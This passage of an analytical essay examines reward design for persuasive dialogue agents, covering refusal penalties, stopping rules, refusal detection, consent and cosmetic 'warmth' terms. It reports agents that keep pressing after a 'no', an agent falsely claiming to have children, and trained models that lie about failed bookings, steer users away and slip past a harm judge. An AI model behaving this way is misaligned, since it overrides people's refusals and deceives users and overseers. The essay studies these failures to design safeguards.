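With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the bonus would have to exceed 2.8 to stop the agent from making the second request. A bonus of that size would bring the score of a politely closed refusal to about −0.2, compared with −1 for an undecided conversation, so the agent would do better to steer undecided people towards a refusal.

The multiplier method enforces the average cap, which leaves the same ten people exposed. That may be acceptable for those who misunderstood the request and would welcome a second chance, but it is less acceptable for those who find it hard to refuse.

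Unlike a penalty, a stopping rule doesn't let the agent give up some reward for the chance to ask again. When the detector recognises a refusal, a program outside the model replaces the agent's next message with a short thank-you and ends the request. In the example, the detector misses 20 refusals, so more people hear a second request than under the penalty. But only two of the ten persuadable people hear one, compared with all ten under the penalty.

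Liu and colleagues' environment allows two rejections before it ends a conversation. Lowering that limit to zero would approximate a rule for stopping after a refusal. During training, this would remove any gain from asking again. But the agent would never practise replying after a refusal, so its behaviour after one would depend on what the model had learned earlier. The rule would therefore have to stay in place when the agent talks to real people.

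Unlike the rule, a high enough penalty in training can teach an agent to stop even after refusals that the detector misses, as long as the agent can't predict which ones those will be. In the example, a penalty of 3 would mean that nobody hears a second request. The rule is still useful alongside the penalty because it stops the agent after a detected refusal even when asking again would bring more reward despite the penalty. The combination works less well if the agent learns to recognise which refusals the detector misses.

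### Agents with no way to stop

A reward can teach an agent to stop only if the agent is able to stop. An agent that writes its own replies can in principle write "That's fine, thank you for your time." But GRPO makes this reply more probable only if the agent tries it during training. If all four conversations in a group continue after a refusal, the penalty for continuing cancels out. An agent that stops after 2% of refusals would produce at least one stop in only about 8% of groups of four. The developer might first have to show the agent examples of how to accept a refusal.

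Other agents choose from a fixed list of moves. At each turn of the donation task, a language model in *DialogXpert* proposes four moves from a list of 19. A small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the one with the highest expected reward, and a language model writes one short, persuasive sentence to carry it out. The system also estimates the persuadee's emotions from their replies and uses them in choosing the move.

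Four of the 19 moves are requests for a donation, a particular sum, a confirmation or a larger gift, and most of the others are appeals and questions. None of the 19 lets the agent accept a refusal and end the conversation. The closest is "Thank", in which the agent thanks the persuadee for their time or for considering a donation, but the agent still has to choose another move on its next turn. The most direct response to a refusal is to ask why the person is unwilling to donate.

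The system can detect a refusal because another language model judges the conversation after each turn, and one of its four possible verdicts is that the persuadee has explicitly refused. Yet a conversation ends only when the persuadee decides to donate or when it reaches the limit of eight turns. Rakib and colleagues do not state the points for each verdict in the donation task, but in their emotional-support task the four verdicts score −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the donation task uses a similar scale, the agent loses points on every remaining turn after a refusal and can recover only by changing the person's mind. To make stopping possible, the developers would have to add a closing move, let it end the conversation and give that ending a score.

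The agent built by Zeng and colleagues chooses among 27 strategies. They name only some of these, so the list may include one for ending the conversation. Even if it does, the agent usually carries out a strategy by reusing a sentence from PersuasionForGood, whose persuaders had instructions to keep going. The researchers allowed at most three donation requests in the conversations they generated for training, but they mention no such limit for the trained agent, which chooses the strategy with the highest expected reward.

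*PersuaRL* (2026) presents an agent that sells insurance. Its rewards include terms for matching the user's intent, fitting the context and avoiding words from the previous reply. A language-model judge adds points for persuasiveness, negotiation and user engagement. None of these measures whether the agent stops after a "no", and ending the conversation might lower its engagement score.

None of the trained persuaders discussed so far has an explicit refusal term in its reward. Such terms may exist elsewhere, perhaps in health counselling or in unpublished commercial systems. But they are not standard in this field, even though many of these rewards already penalise repeated words.

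An agent may still stop in some situations without such a term. In *Never say never* (2026), a language model wrote messages encouraging a patient to attend physiotherapy. In all 14 scenarios, it stopped persuading when the patient mentioned flu-like symptoms. When the patient mentioned knee pain, it usually suggested an adjusted session. When the patient said they were not in the mood, it never offered an alternative and asked for the reason in only two scenarios, both of which gave the patient's age as 85. The model seems to have stopped more readily for illness than for unwillingness. That would be the wrong standard for donations, because people don't need a good reason to keep their money.

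### A penalty for changing one's mind

The reward used by Zeng and colleagues includes a term related to withdrawal, a penalty for changes of mind. At each turn, the agent receives 0.4 times an agreement score plus 0.4 times a donation score, minus 0.2 times a change-of-mind score. The researchers say only that they chose these weights from experience. Their printed formula also uses the change-of-mind symbol for the agreement score, which would reward changes of mind, but the surrounding text shows that this is a misprint.

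The paper describes the penalty as a way to discourage people from going back on an agreement. But its count of changes of mind in PersuasionForGood includes both people who agreed in the chat and then gave nothing and people who gave money without having agreed in the chat. If the change-of-mind predictor learned from this count, the agent loses points for both kinds of reversal.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the three scores is either 0 or 1 and applies once per conversation. The four possible outcomes then earn:

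| In the chat | In the private box | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Gives the full $2 | 0.8 |
| Agrees | Gives nothing | 0.2 |
| Does not agree | Gives the full $2 | 0.2 |
| Does not agree | Gives nothing | 0 |

The agent receives more reward from a promise that the person later breaks than from an honest refusal, because the penalty for a broken promise is only half the reward for getting someone to agree. Pressing a reluctant person into saying "ok" would therefore increase the agent's reward, even if it could predict that they would give nothing.

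The third row is also odd. A woman who declines in the chat, thinks it over in peace and then gives $2 has probably made a freer choice than someone who gives in during the conversation. Yet the agent earns a quarter of the reward it would have received if she had also agreed in the chat, so the reward favours getting a commitment on the spot over leaving her to decide.

The penalty applies only to the agent, so the persuadee keeps her right to withdraw, but it gives the agent an interest in whether she uses that right. In the donation task, she withdraws after the conversation, so the agent can influence her decision only beforehand, for example by getting her to repeat her promise. If the agent also handled cancellations, the penalty would give it a direct reason to obstruct them.

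The developer could fix this simply by giving no points for agreement in the chat. With the other weights unchanged, a broken promise would earn −0.2 and an honest refusal 0, so the agent would no longer gain by collecting empty promises. The developer should also apply the penalty only when someone agrees and then withdraws, so that it does not discourage later donations from people who first declined.

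Zeng and colleagues report that agents trained with the penalty had lower predicted change-of-mind totals and slightly higher predicted donation totals. But the change-of-mind predictor explained only about 6% of the variation in the human data, so real people might not keep their promises any better.

### One question after a "no"

A rule that ends every conversation at the first "no" can also be bad for people. Someone might decline because they think they have to enter bank details, when the donation would come out of their task payment. "Not really" might mean the person does not want to give, or only that they do not want to hear about the charity's history.

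Persistence can sometimes protect the person who refuses. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to persuade residents to evacuate as a wildfire approaches. The agent chooses among several styles of persuasion, and the reward is 1 if the resident agrees to evacuate and 0 otherwise. The incentive to keep asking is therefore much the same as in the donation task, but the case for asking is stronger because some residents in the scenarios do not realise how serious the fire is, and others need a vehicle or directions. If a resident refuses because they have no car, asking why allows the operator to send one.

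In the donation task, when someone declines because "money is tight", the persuader cannot remove that obstacle. If the agent asks why she is unwilling and uses her answer to choose its next appeal, the question is part of the persuasion. A question about what she meant, such as "Is that a no, or would you like to know how the donation works first?", is easier to justify. It seems legitimate when her answer is ambiguous or shows that she has misunderstood the request, but a clear refusal such as "No, thank you" needs no clarification. The agent should ask the question only once, add no new appeal, and stop unless she clearly says that she wants to continue.

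If the agent could ask whether a person has refused without being penalized, this would create a loophole. Even if only 1% of people responded to the question by accepting, the agent would gain 0.06 points on average. Training would then favor asking the question after every refusal and making it more persuasive, for example "Is that a no, even for a hungry child?" One solution is to have the program that enforces the stopping rule ask instead. When the detector is unsure, the program could send a fixed question with two equally easy answers and return control to the agent only if the person chooses to continue.

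### Rules for human fundraisers and callers

Human fundraisers may also be tempted to keep asking after a refusal, and regulators have mostly responded with rules about when to stop. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids professional fundraisers from calling people who have told the charity not to call. People do not have to give a reason, and the request applies to everyone the charity hires to call, not only the person who heard it. The rule does not cover calls by a charity's own staff or volunteers.

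This protection applies only after someone asks not to be called again. "I don't want to donate" is not such a request, and the rule doesn't limit how often a caller may repeat an appeal during one call. A persuasive agent could therefore behave as badly after a refusal as the agents described above and still follow an equivalent rule. The United Kingdom's Code of Fundraising Practice has gone further, requiring fundraisers to stop asking once a person clearly indicates that they do not want to continue. This is closer to what a refusal term would reward, although fundraisers must still judge what counts as a clear indication.

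The American rule is stricter about ending the call when a sales or fundraising message is recorded. If a person could answer, the message must let them opt out at any time by voice or by pressing a key. Opting out must add the number to the do-not-call list and end the call immediately. A chat agent could offer the same option with a button marked "Stop asking me", so that no detector would have to interpret the refusal. A written "no" should still count even if the person hasn't found the button.

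Violations of the FTC rule can bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per call. Even if the regulator caught only one violation in a thousand, a $50,000 penalty would cost a caller an average of $50 per violation, which is probably more than the caller could expect to raise from someone who has already asked to be left alone. But regulators often settle for less than the maximum, so the actual deterrent is weaker.

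Unlike the rewards above, the do-not-call list also covers what happens after the conversation. An agent with no record of earlier chats could politely accept a woman's refusal today and ask her again tomorrow. To prevent this, the charity would have to store her refusal outside the model and check it before the agent contacts her again.

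## Reading refusal and consent from a conversation

A program has to recognise a refusal before it can store it or stop in response. Refusal terms and stopping rules both rely on a refusal detector, which may be a classifier or a language-model judge. Detection is harder because many people decline without saying "no", though everyone involved may still understand what they mean.

### How people decline

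Conversation analysts study everyday talk by transcribing recordings in enough detail to show pauses of a fifth of a second. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) used this research to argue that courses teaching young women to refuse unwanted sex with a plain "no" ignore how people refuse most things.

People who accept an invitation generally do so at once and in simple words, sometimes before the other speaker has finished. Refusals tend to be slower and longer, and they usually include some of these parts:

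- a delay, such as a pause or an audible breath
- a preface, such as "well" or "uh"
- a palliative, which softens the refusal with thanks, a compliment, an apology or a promise for another time
- an account, which gives a reason and usually presents the speaker as unable to accept, whether or not they are willing

In one example, Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. She waits four-tenths of a second and answers, "Well, it'd be great but we promised Carol already." Her reply has all four parts but doesn't contain the word "no".

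A persuadee may write, "I'd like to help, but money is tight this month." In everyday conversation, this is an ordinary refusal: she says something kind, then gives a reason she can't donate. A detector that looks for an explicit "no" would miss it, and the agent could then treat her lack of money as a problem to solve by asking for 50 cents.

Even a "yes" can work as a refusal. In another recording, one person asks another to make a phone call that evening and gets a half-hearted "yeah". After a brief pause, the first speaker says "please", as though the answer had been no. Kitzinger and Frith point out that trying to persuade someone shows you have understood that they are unwilling. If a detector finds no refusal in "money is tight" but the agent makes a new appeal or asks for a smaller sum, the agent is responding as people do to a refusal. Developers could check persuasive agents by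 collecting such cases for people to review.

Kitzinger and Frith conclude that men who claim not to understand indirect refusals are making a self-interested excuse, because they use and recognise such refusals in the rest of their lives. O'Byrne (2006) tested part of this claim in two focus groups with young men and found that they recognised refusals without the word "no". A language model that can tailor an appeal to someone who is short of money can probably also recognise her reply as a polite refusal, so a developer who claimed otherwise would seem to be making a similar excuse.

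The evidence comes from recorded speech, though, and Kitzinger and Frith's own data come from 58 female students who discussed how they would refuse sex but were not recorded refusing anything. A pause loses most of its meaning in a text chat, since a persuadee who takes half a minute to answer may be reluctant, a slow typist or busy with something else. Conversation analysts also claim to know only how listeners respond, not what a speaker wants. A detector trained on their findings could learn which replies people treat as refusals, but not whether a particular person wanted to give.

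### Six replies to one request

Suppose an agent asks, "Would you like to give $1 to Save the Children?" These are six possible replies:

| Reply | Most likely reading | Why a reader might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "No, thank you." | Refusal | She may be declining only the sum of $1. |
| "Charities waste most of what they get." | Objection | She may have decided already and be giving her reason. |
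| "How much of it reaches the children?" | Question | She may be playing for time. |
| "Maybe when I get paid." | Deferral | Promising to do something later is a common way to refuse politely. |
| "I suppose so, ok." | Reluctant yes | In speech, a listener might well hear this as a "no". |
| "Yes, I'd love to." | Yes | She may want to please the agent or end the conversation. |

The readings in the middle four rows matter most, because they determine what the agent should do next. An objection or a question seems to call for an answer, but if the same words are a refusal, answering puts unwanted pressure on the persuadee. A detector often cannot identify the right reading from the persuadee's last message alone, so it also needs the earlier conversation. For example, "Maybe when I get paid" is more likely to be a refusal if the persuadee has already given two other reasons.

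The agent's question also affects what an answer means. In a sample dialogue from *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, an agent asks whether a user would like to learn more about the charity. The user answers "Not really" and mentions having little time and children to worry about. Strictly speaking, the user has declined only information, since the agent has not yet asked for money. Most readers would probably think the user wanted to end the conversation, but the agent goes on to make an emotional appeal about children dying of cholera.

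Agents also fail when the refusal is clear. In another sample dialogue, a user answers a request with "Nope, but thanks anyway", and the agent asks for "even a small donation of $1". This agent had learned by imitating the most successful quarter of the human conversations. Hong and colleagues describe some of the agents they trained without reinforcement learning as overly aggressive after a refusal. A better detector would help here only if detecting a refusal changed the agent's reward or the rules of the conversation.

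### ResPer

Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, trained a classifier to recognise how people resist persuasion. They labelled 530 conversations from PersuasionForGood and 800 in which a buyer and a seller haggle over goods from the website Craigslist. Each utterance received one of seven labels for resistance, or the label "not a strategy", which covers greetings, agreement and small talk. In the donation task, the labels work like this:

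| Label | Sample reply | Share of persuadees' utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.2% |
| Counter-argument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.3% |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.5% |
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.2% |
| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | 1.6% |
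| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | 1.8% |
| Self-assertion | "Not today" | 0.9% |
| Not a strategy | | 81.6% |

The labels describe how people resist, so none of them exactly matches "refusal". Self-assertion comes closest, because it covers explicit refusals without a reason. But in many contexts people also refuse by saying "I have my own children" (self-pity), stating a personal preference (personal choice) or promising to give later (hesitance). A detector that counts only self-assertion would find refusals in about 1% of utterances, and one that counts all four labels would find them in about 7%. A stopping rule could therefore apply about seven times as often, depending on which definition the developer chooses.

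Four of the researchers labelled 12 donation conversations in several rounds, discussing disagreements and revising the instructions after each one. They reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.787, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is high here because most utterances have the same label. If the 12 conversations had the usual mix of labels, people who labelled at random in the same proportions would agree about 67% of the time, and a kappa of 0.787 would mean that the researchers agreed on about 93% of utterances. The kappa for the Craigslist conversations was 0.790.

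These are good results, but the researchers then divided up the remaining conversations and labelled them separately, so most labels depend on one reader's judgment. In one sample conversation, a persuadee says "thanks i will definitely check it out" and later "I will certainly consider it". The first reply is labelled as hesitance and the second as no strategy, although both seem to put off the decision politely.

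Dutt and colleagues report the classifier's performance as an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of actual cases that the classifier finds) with precision (the share of its findings that are right). A perfect classifier scores 1. ResPer scored 0.558 on the donation conversations and 0.662 on the Craigslist ones when every label counted equally. When common labels counted for more, it scored 0.828 on the donation data, but a program that labelled every utterance "not a strategy" would score about 0.73 by that method without finding any resistance.

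ResPer's most common mistake was failing to detect any resistance, which in a refusal detector would lead to more unwanted requests. It also confused self-assertion with self-pity. It had few explicit refusals to learn from. The whole donation dataset probably contains about 90, based on the share in the table and assuming that persuadees wrote about half of the roughly 19,000 utterances.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because ResPer builds on BERT, a much older and smaller language model than those in today's chatbots. A current model would probably find many of the refusals that ResPer missed. Someone would still have to decide whether "I will certainly consider it" counts as a refusal, and when two careful readers disagree, a detector cannot match both of their judgments.

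Dutt and colleagues also used the labels to predict whether a persuadee would refuse to donate. The F1 score was 0.618 using the persuadee's resistance, 0.588 using the persuader's strategies and 0.646 using both, compared with about 0.5 for a coin toss. Explicit refusals had the strongest association with not donating, but asking for information also had a statistically significant one. The researchers suggest that some persuadees ask where the money goes to find a reason to decline, such as preferring to help children in their own country. A detector that treats every question as a sign of interest would therefore misclassify some persuadees.

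### False alarms and missed refusals

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when refusals are rare. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 replies are refusals. A detector with a recall of 80% finds 64 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 920 replies that are not refusals, which produces 46 false alarms. Of its 110 alarms, 64 are correct, or 58%.

The same detector would do much better or worse with a different share of refusals:

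| Refusals per 1,000 replies | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 46 | 58% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 94% |

The top row is close to the share of explicit refusals in Dutt and colleagues' data. The bottom row might describe replies to a direct request for money. A developer could therefore improve the detector's precision by running it only after the agent has asked for something, but it would then miss people who decline before the agent asks.

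A more sensitive detector would miss fewer refusals but raise more false alarms. If its recall were 95% and its specificity 85%, it would miss 4 of the 80 refusals among the 1,000 replies instead of 16, but raise 138 false alarms instead of 46. It would catch 12 more refusals and raise 92 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed refusal is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm.

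How much worse a missed refusal is than a false alarm depends on what happens after each error. When the detector misses a refusal, someone who has already declined has to decline again, and may give in. If a false alarm ends the conversation for good, a person who only wanted to know where the money goes gets no answer, and the charity may lose a donation. If the closing message invites them to ask questions or donate later, they lose very little. If the program asks its fixed question whenever the detector is unsure, a false alarm only adds one unnecessary question, and it seems reasonable to treat a missed refusal as far worse.

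The total number of errors also doesn't measure how they are distributed among users. A detector is more likely to miss indirect refusals, and the people who refuse indirectly may include many who find it hard to say no. If so, people who find it hard to say no will receive more repeated requests than people who are blunt. An agent can also recognise indirectness. The earlier comparison of penalties assumed that the agent could not predict which refusals the detector would miss. But if an agent learns that "money is tight" rarely triggers the detector, it can keep asking people who talk like this.

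### Promises in the chat and donations afterwards

Agreeing to donate in a conversation does not always predict what a person will give. In the 300 PersuasionForGood conversations that Wang and colleagues annotated, 236 persuadees agreed to donate during the chat. When they entered the amount privately afterwards, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they promised and 7 gave more.

The researchers give these figures as 43%, 11% and 3% of those who agreed, but they would be 37%, 9% and 3% of 236 people. All three of the researchers' percentages fit a total of about 205, so they may have left some people out, perhaps those who did the task more than once. Either way, only about six in ten of the people who said yes gave anything.

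The others did not necessarily agree under pressure from the persuader, who in this case was human. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the money leaving their pay, and others may have regarded the whole conversation, including the promise, as role play. The instruction to keep talking until they agreed also gave them a reason to say yes that was unrelated to the charity. Wang and colleagues found weak evidence that agreeable people kept their word more often, but it was not statistically significant.

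A broken promise shows that the "yes" in the transcript was a poor record of what the person wanted to do when nobody was asking. This matters for training because many systems learn from the transcript alone. In the user study by Hong and colleagues, for example, the reward was the amount people agreed to give.

### What consent requires

If a transcript contains no refusal, the persuadee has not necessarily consented. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent to the use of personal data as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. It also requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give. These conditions were never meant for donations, but they carry over fairly well. Silence would not count as agreement, and "I suppose so, ok" might be too ambiguous.

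*Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of affirmative consent to social media. The idea comes from feminist campaigns against sexual violence, which objected that the slogan "no means no" makes women responsible for refusing. Under affirmative consent, "no" is the default and only a willing "yes" changes it. Im and colleagues require consent to be voluntary, informed, revertible (open to withdrawal at any time), specific and unburdensome (not too much effort to give or refuse).

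They include enthusiasm in "voluntary", and the booklet *Building Consentful Tech* likewise says that someone who isn't excited has not consented. This seems too strict for donations, since a person may give $1 out of duty, without excitement, and still choose freely. Requiring enthusiasm could also encourage an agent to work on the donor's mood until she sounds cheerful enough. But the requirement does draw attention to reluctant agreement, which a persuasion reward counts as a complete success.

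Someone who reads the transcript can check some of these conditions better than others:

| Condition | What a reader can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Whether the agent repeated requests, used guilt or made threats | Whether she feared losing her pay or felt unable to refuse |
| Informed | What the agent told her and whether it was true | What she understood or believed |
| Specific | Whether the agent named the charity and the sum before she agreed | What she thought her "ok" referred to |
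| Open to withdrawal | Whether the agent explained how to change her mind | Whether she can really do so later |
| Unburdensome | How often she had to refuse | How much effort or embarrassment this cost her |

A transcript is therefore better evidence against consent than for it, since a single false statement may be enough to show that someone was not properly informed. In the sample dialogue about cholera, just after the user mentions their own children, the agent says, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them suffer." This is false, because the agent is a program. If the user had then donated out of sympathy for another parent, their consent would not have been informed.

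No comparable sentence could establish that consent was free. "I'm happy to give and nobody is pressuring me" is good evidence in most conversations, but an agent could ask people to say this before accepting their money. Im and colleagues also cite research on how power relationships affect what people agree to. In the donation task, a participant's worry about her pay may not show in the chat.

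### Refusals that nobody gets to voice

The agent partly determines the detector's input, because a refusal normally answers a request, and the agent chooses whether and how to ask. "Would you like to donate?" makes it easy to say no. If the agent instead asks "Would you prefer to give one dollar or two?", both of the answers it offers are donations, and a persuadee who wants to give nothing has to reject the question itself, which takes more confidence.

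People also try to prevent refusals in ordinary conversation. In one of Kitzinger and Frith's examples, a host tells two guests that they can stay. When nobody answers for four-tenths of a second, the host adds that there is plenty of room. The host has noticed that a refusal may be coming and removes a possible reason for it. Among friends this is usually considerate. An agent that has learned to recognise hesitation could do the same with every persuadee, adding a new reason to donate whenever a refusal seems likely.

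A hypothetical example shows how this would affect the record. Two agents each talk to 100 people, 40 of whom do not want to give. Both agents always stop after a stated refusal.

| What the 40 unwilling people do | Agent asks "Would you like to donate?" | Agent asks "One dollar or two?" |
|---|---|---|
| Say no | 36 | 12 |
| Change the subject or leave | 4 | 16 |
| Choose a sum | 0 | 12 |

Neither agent asks again after a "no", so both fully satisfy a refusal term. The agent that offers a choice of one dollar or two also collects 12 additional promises and appears to meet less resistance. A developer who checked only how it behaves after refusals would have no reason to object to it.

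Experiments on other tasks suggest that training can produce this kind of avoidance. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated users' approval and disapproval. In one task, a model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure, but tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on without mentioning the failure, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

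Adding a judge that removed harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. If they changed their minds, it had no failed booking to report. The judge often failed to flag this tactic as harmful.

A refusal term could have a similar effect if the agent gets more reward for preventing a detectable refusal than for stopping after one. In another task, the models learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who would reward it, even when these were just 2% of users. An agent might likewise ask most people openly and use "one dollar or two?" only with those it expects to give in.

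This is an analogy, because Williams and colleagues did not study donations, real users or refusals. They designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable and admit that it is unrealistic in some of the tasks. The experiments show that a model can learn to prevent an event that would reduce its reward, but not how often a persuasive agent would do so.

A developer can reduce the reward an agent gets from suppressing refusals by controlling how the question is asked. For instance, a donation might earn reward only if the persuadee chose it on a fixed screen where "nothing" was as easy to select as any sum. The developer should also count how many people had a clear opportunity to decline and how many left without answering. A fall in refusals is a good sign only if both counts have stayed the same.

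### Remedies outside the transcript

Some of the missing information is easy to get by asking the persuadee directly, through a channel the agent doesn't control. The simplest such channel is a "Stop asking me" button that stays visible throughout the conversation. A person who finds a bare "no" rude may not mind pressing it, since it requires no apology or excuse. A gentler label, such as "Not today", might make it easier to use.

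Kitzinger and Frith's criticism of refusal training also applies to the button. They feared that if courses insist on the word "no", other ways of refusing will seem open to doubt. A charity might similarly argue that a woman who wrote "money is tight" can't have minded the next request, because she didn't press the button. A written refusal therefore has to count as well. The agent should also have no opportunity to discourage people from pressing the button, for example by saying that it would disappoint the children.

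Asking people to confirm later gives those who agreed reluctantly a chance to back out. In PersuasionForGood, the private text box served as this confirmation, and it stopped 88 promises from becoming donations. A real charity could send a link the next day, with no sum filled in, and take no money from anyone who ignores it. Im and colleagues think the rigidity of software can be useful in such cases, because a program can make consent a mandatory step. They also warn that requiring it everywhere would greatly burden users.

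The delay would also lose some willing donors. Suppose 100 people say yes in the chat and 60 of them want to give, which is roughly the proportion in PersuasionForGood. If a tenth of those 60 forget to confirm, the charity loses 6 willing donations and avoids taking money from 40 people who didn't want to give. This seems an acceptable trade-off for donations, though perhaps not for urgent decisions such as whether to evacuate. Using confirmed donations as the reward also removes the incentive to collect empty promises, as long as the agent can't contact people again before they confirm.

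Neither the button nor the confirmation shows how much pressure the donors felt. The charity could ask them afterwards, in private, whether they had felt able to refuse. Researchers can question a simulated persuadee after every turn without affecting the conversation, but a real person would notice, so one question at the end is more practical. The answers should go to someone other than the agent's developers, and the form should make clear that they won't affect the person's pay or donation. If 10% of 200 people report pressure, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, enough to detect a serious problem but not a slight one.

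These reports measure pressure more directly than any score computed from the transcript. But if developers used them as a reward, an agent could learn to influence them, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments did with other user feedback. The agent might reduce reported pressure by asking less often, or it might flatter people towards the end of the conversation so that they leave in a good mood. If developers use the reports only to check the finished agent, training won't reward the agent for influencing them.

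## When soft terms change the wording but not the pressure

A soft term is cosmetic if it changes the agent's wording but not what the agent asks, how often it asks or whether it stops. A well-meaning developer can still end up with one. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect a term that scores only wording to be cosmetic, and giving it more weight doesn't help.

### The separation argument

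Each reply combines a request, a, with a wording, w. The request is what the agent does, such as asking for $1, asking for 50 cents or asking for nothing more. Suppose that the persuasion outcome depends only on the request and the soft score only on the wording. The reward is then

R(a, w) = f(a) + g(w).

Now compare two requests in the same wording:

R(a₁, w) − R(a₂, w) = f(a₁) − f(a₂).

The soft score cancels out, so whichever request earned more without the soft term still earns more with it, by the same margin. The agent gets the highest reward by choosing the request with the highest f and, separately, the wording with the highest g. Doubling the weight on g doesn't change which request earns more, because the doubled score also cancels out.

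After the woman declines because money is tight, closing the conversation earns −3 and asking again earns −2.3 on average, given the probabilities assumed earlier. Suppose the soft term adds 0.5 points for warm wording.

| Reply | Outcome | Soft term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK. Goodbye." | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| "That's fine, and thank you for listening." | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| "Give 50 cents, then." | −2.3 | 0 | −2.3 |
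| "I'm so sorry things are hard. Could you manage 50 cents?" | −2.3 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

The agent earns the most reward by asking again, with or without the soft term. The term adds a reward for asking kindly, which raises the agent's courtesy score, but the woman still has to refuse a second time. Even if warmth earned 5 points instead of 0.5, the kind second request would score 0.7 points more than the kind goodbye.

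### What breaks the separation

Wording often affects the outcome. Suppose sympathy makes it easier for the woman to stand by her answer, so a warm second request has a 1% chance of being accepted and a 10% chance of leaving her undecided, compared with 5% and 20% for a blunt one. Suppose also that the developer subtracts 0.5 points for asking again, which is too little to deter a blunt agent, and adds 0.3 points for warmth.

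| Reply | Outcome and penalty | With the soft term |
|---|---|---|
| Stops bluntly | −3 | −3 |
| Stops warmly | −3 | −2.7 |
| Asks again bluntly | **−2.8** | −2.8 |
| Asks again warmly | −3.24 | −2.94 |
| **Best reply** | asks again bluntly | **stops warmly** |

Here a term that scores only wording makes the agent stop, but it can just as easily make the agent keep asking. If warmth raises the chance of acceptance from 5% to 10%, asking again gains 1 point instead of 0.7. A penalty of 0.8 would then deter a blunt agent but not a warm one. Developers should probably worry more about this second case, because persuaders use soft phrases such as "but you are free" when they expect them to help.

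A term that scores the act itself also breaks the separation. A refusal term depends on the act a, so it doesn't cancel when two requests have the same wording. The same is true of a term that scores the persuadee's state, if that state depends on what the agent does. If a second request makes the woman feel pressured however kindly the agent phrases it, a penalty for felt pressure will count against asking again.

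The model's habits matter too. The separation argument identifies the reply with the highest reward, but developers usually penalise drift from a reference model, so training doesn't simply select that reply. With the usual penalty, the ideal result multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model answers refusals like this:

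| | Warm | Blunt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Asks again | 20% | 40% | 60% |

If the soft term triples the relative probability of warm replies and there is no other reward, stopping has a relative weight of 3 × 30 + 10 = 100 and asking again has 3 × 20 + 40 = 100. The agent now stops after 50% of refusals instead of 40%, although the reward does not depend on whether it stops. The rate rises only because warm replies were more common among stops than among further requests in the reference model. If they had been equally common in both, the rate would have stayed at 40%.

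### Training for warmth

Training models to use warmer language does seem to change their other behaviour too. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five language models on the rewrites and tested the models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

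The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The false-belief result means the warm models were also more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

To check whether any retraining would have done this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and they made consistently fewer errors than the warm models. Shorter answers didn't explain the gap either. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, with one exception, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

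The friendly tone changed what the models told people, so it was not cosmetic in the sense used here, although a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), describes it as a small "cosmetic" change. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected the effect, because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and models learn from what people write.

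The effect on a persuasive agent is hard to predict because the researchers used supervised training on examples, with no reward for warmth, and their models answered questions without trying to persuade anyone. An agent that has learned to agree with people might accept "I can't afford it" more readily. It might also agree with a persuadee who wrongly believes that her dollar will go to a particular child. Anyone who adds an empathy term should check what the agent claims as well as when it stops trying to persuade.

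### Phrases that judges overrate

In the separation argument, the soft term at least makes the wording kinder. But if the classifier or judge that computes the term overrates certain phrases, the term can fail to make even the wording kinder.

Suppose an agent can choose among ten sympathetic openings that people would find equally kind, so each should score 0.5. Because of errors, the judge's scores range from 0.3 to 0.7. Training favours the opening that scores 0.7, and the agent starts using it everywhere. The developer sees the average score rise from 0.5 to 0.7, although the agent isn't treating anyone more kindly. People may even like the agent less once they have read the same opening three times.

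*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines a sentiment bias, in which a judge confuses polite or emotional wording with quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases, including sentiment and sycophancy, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

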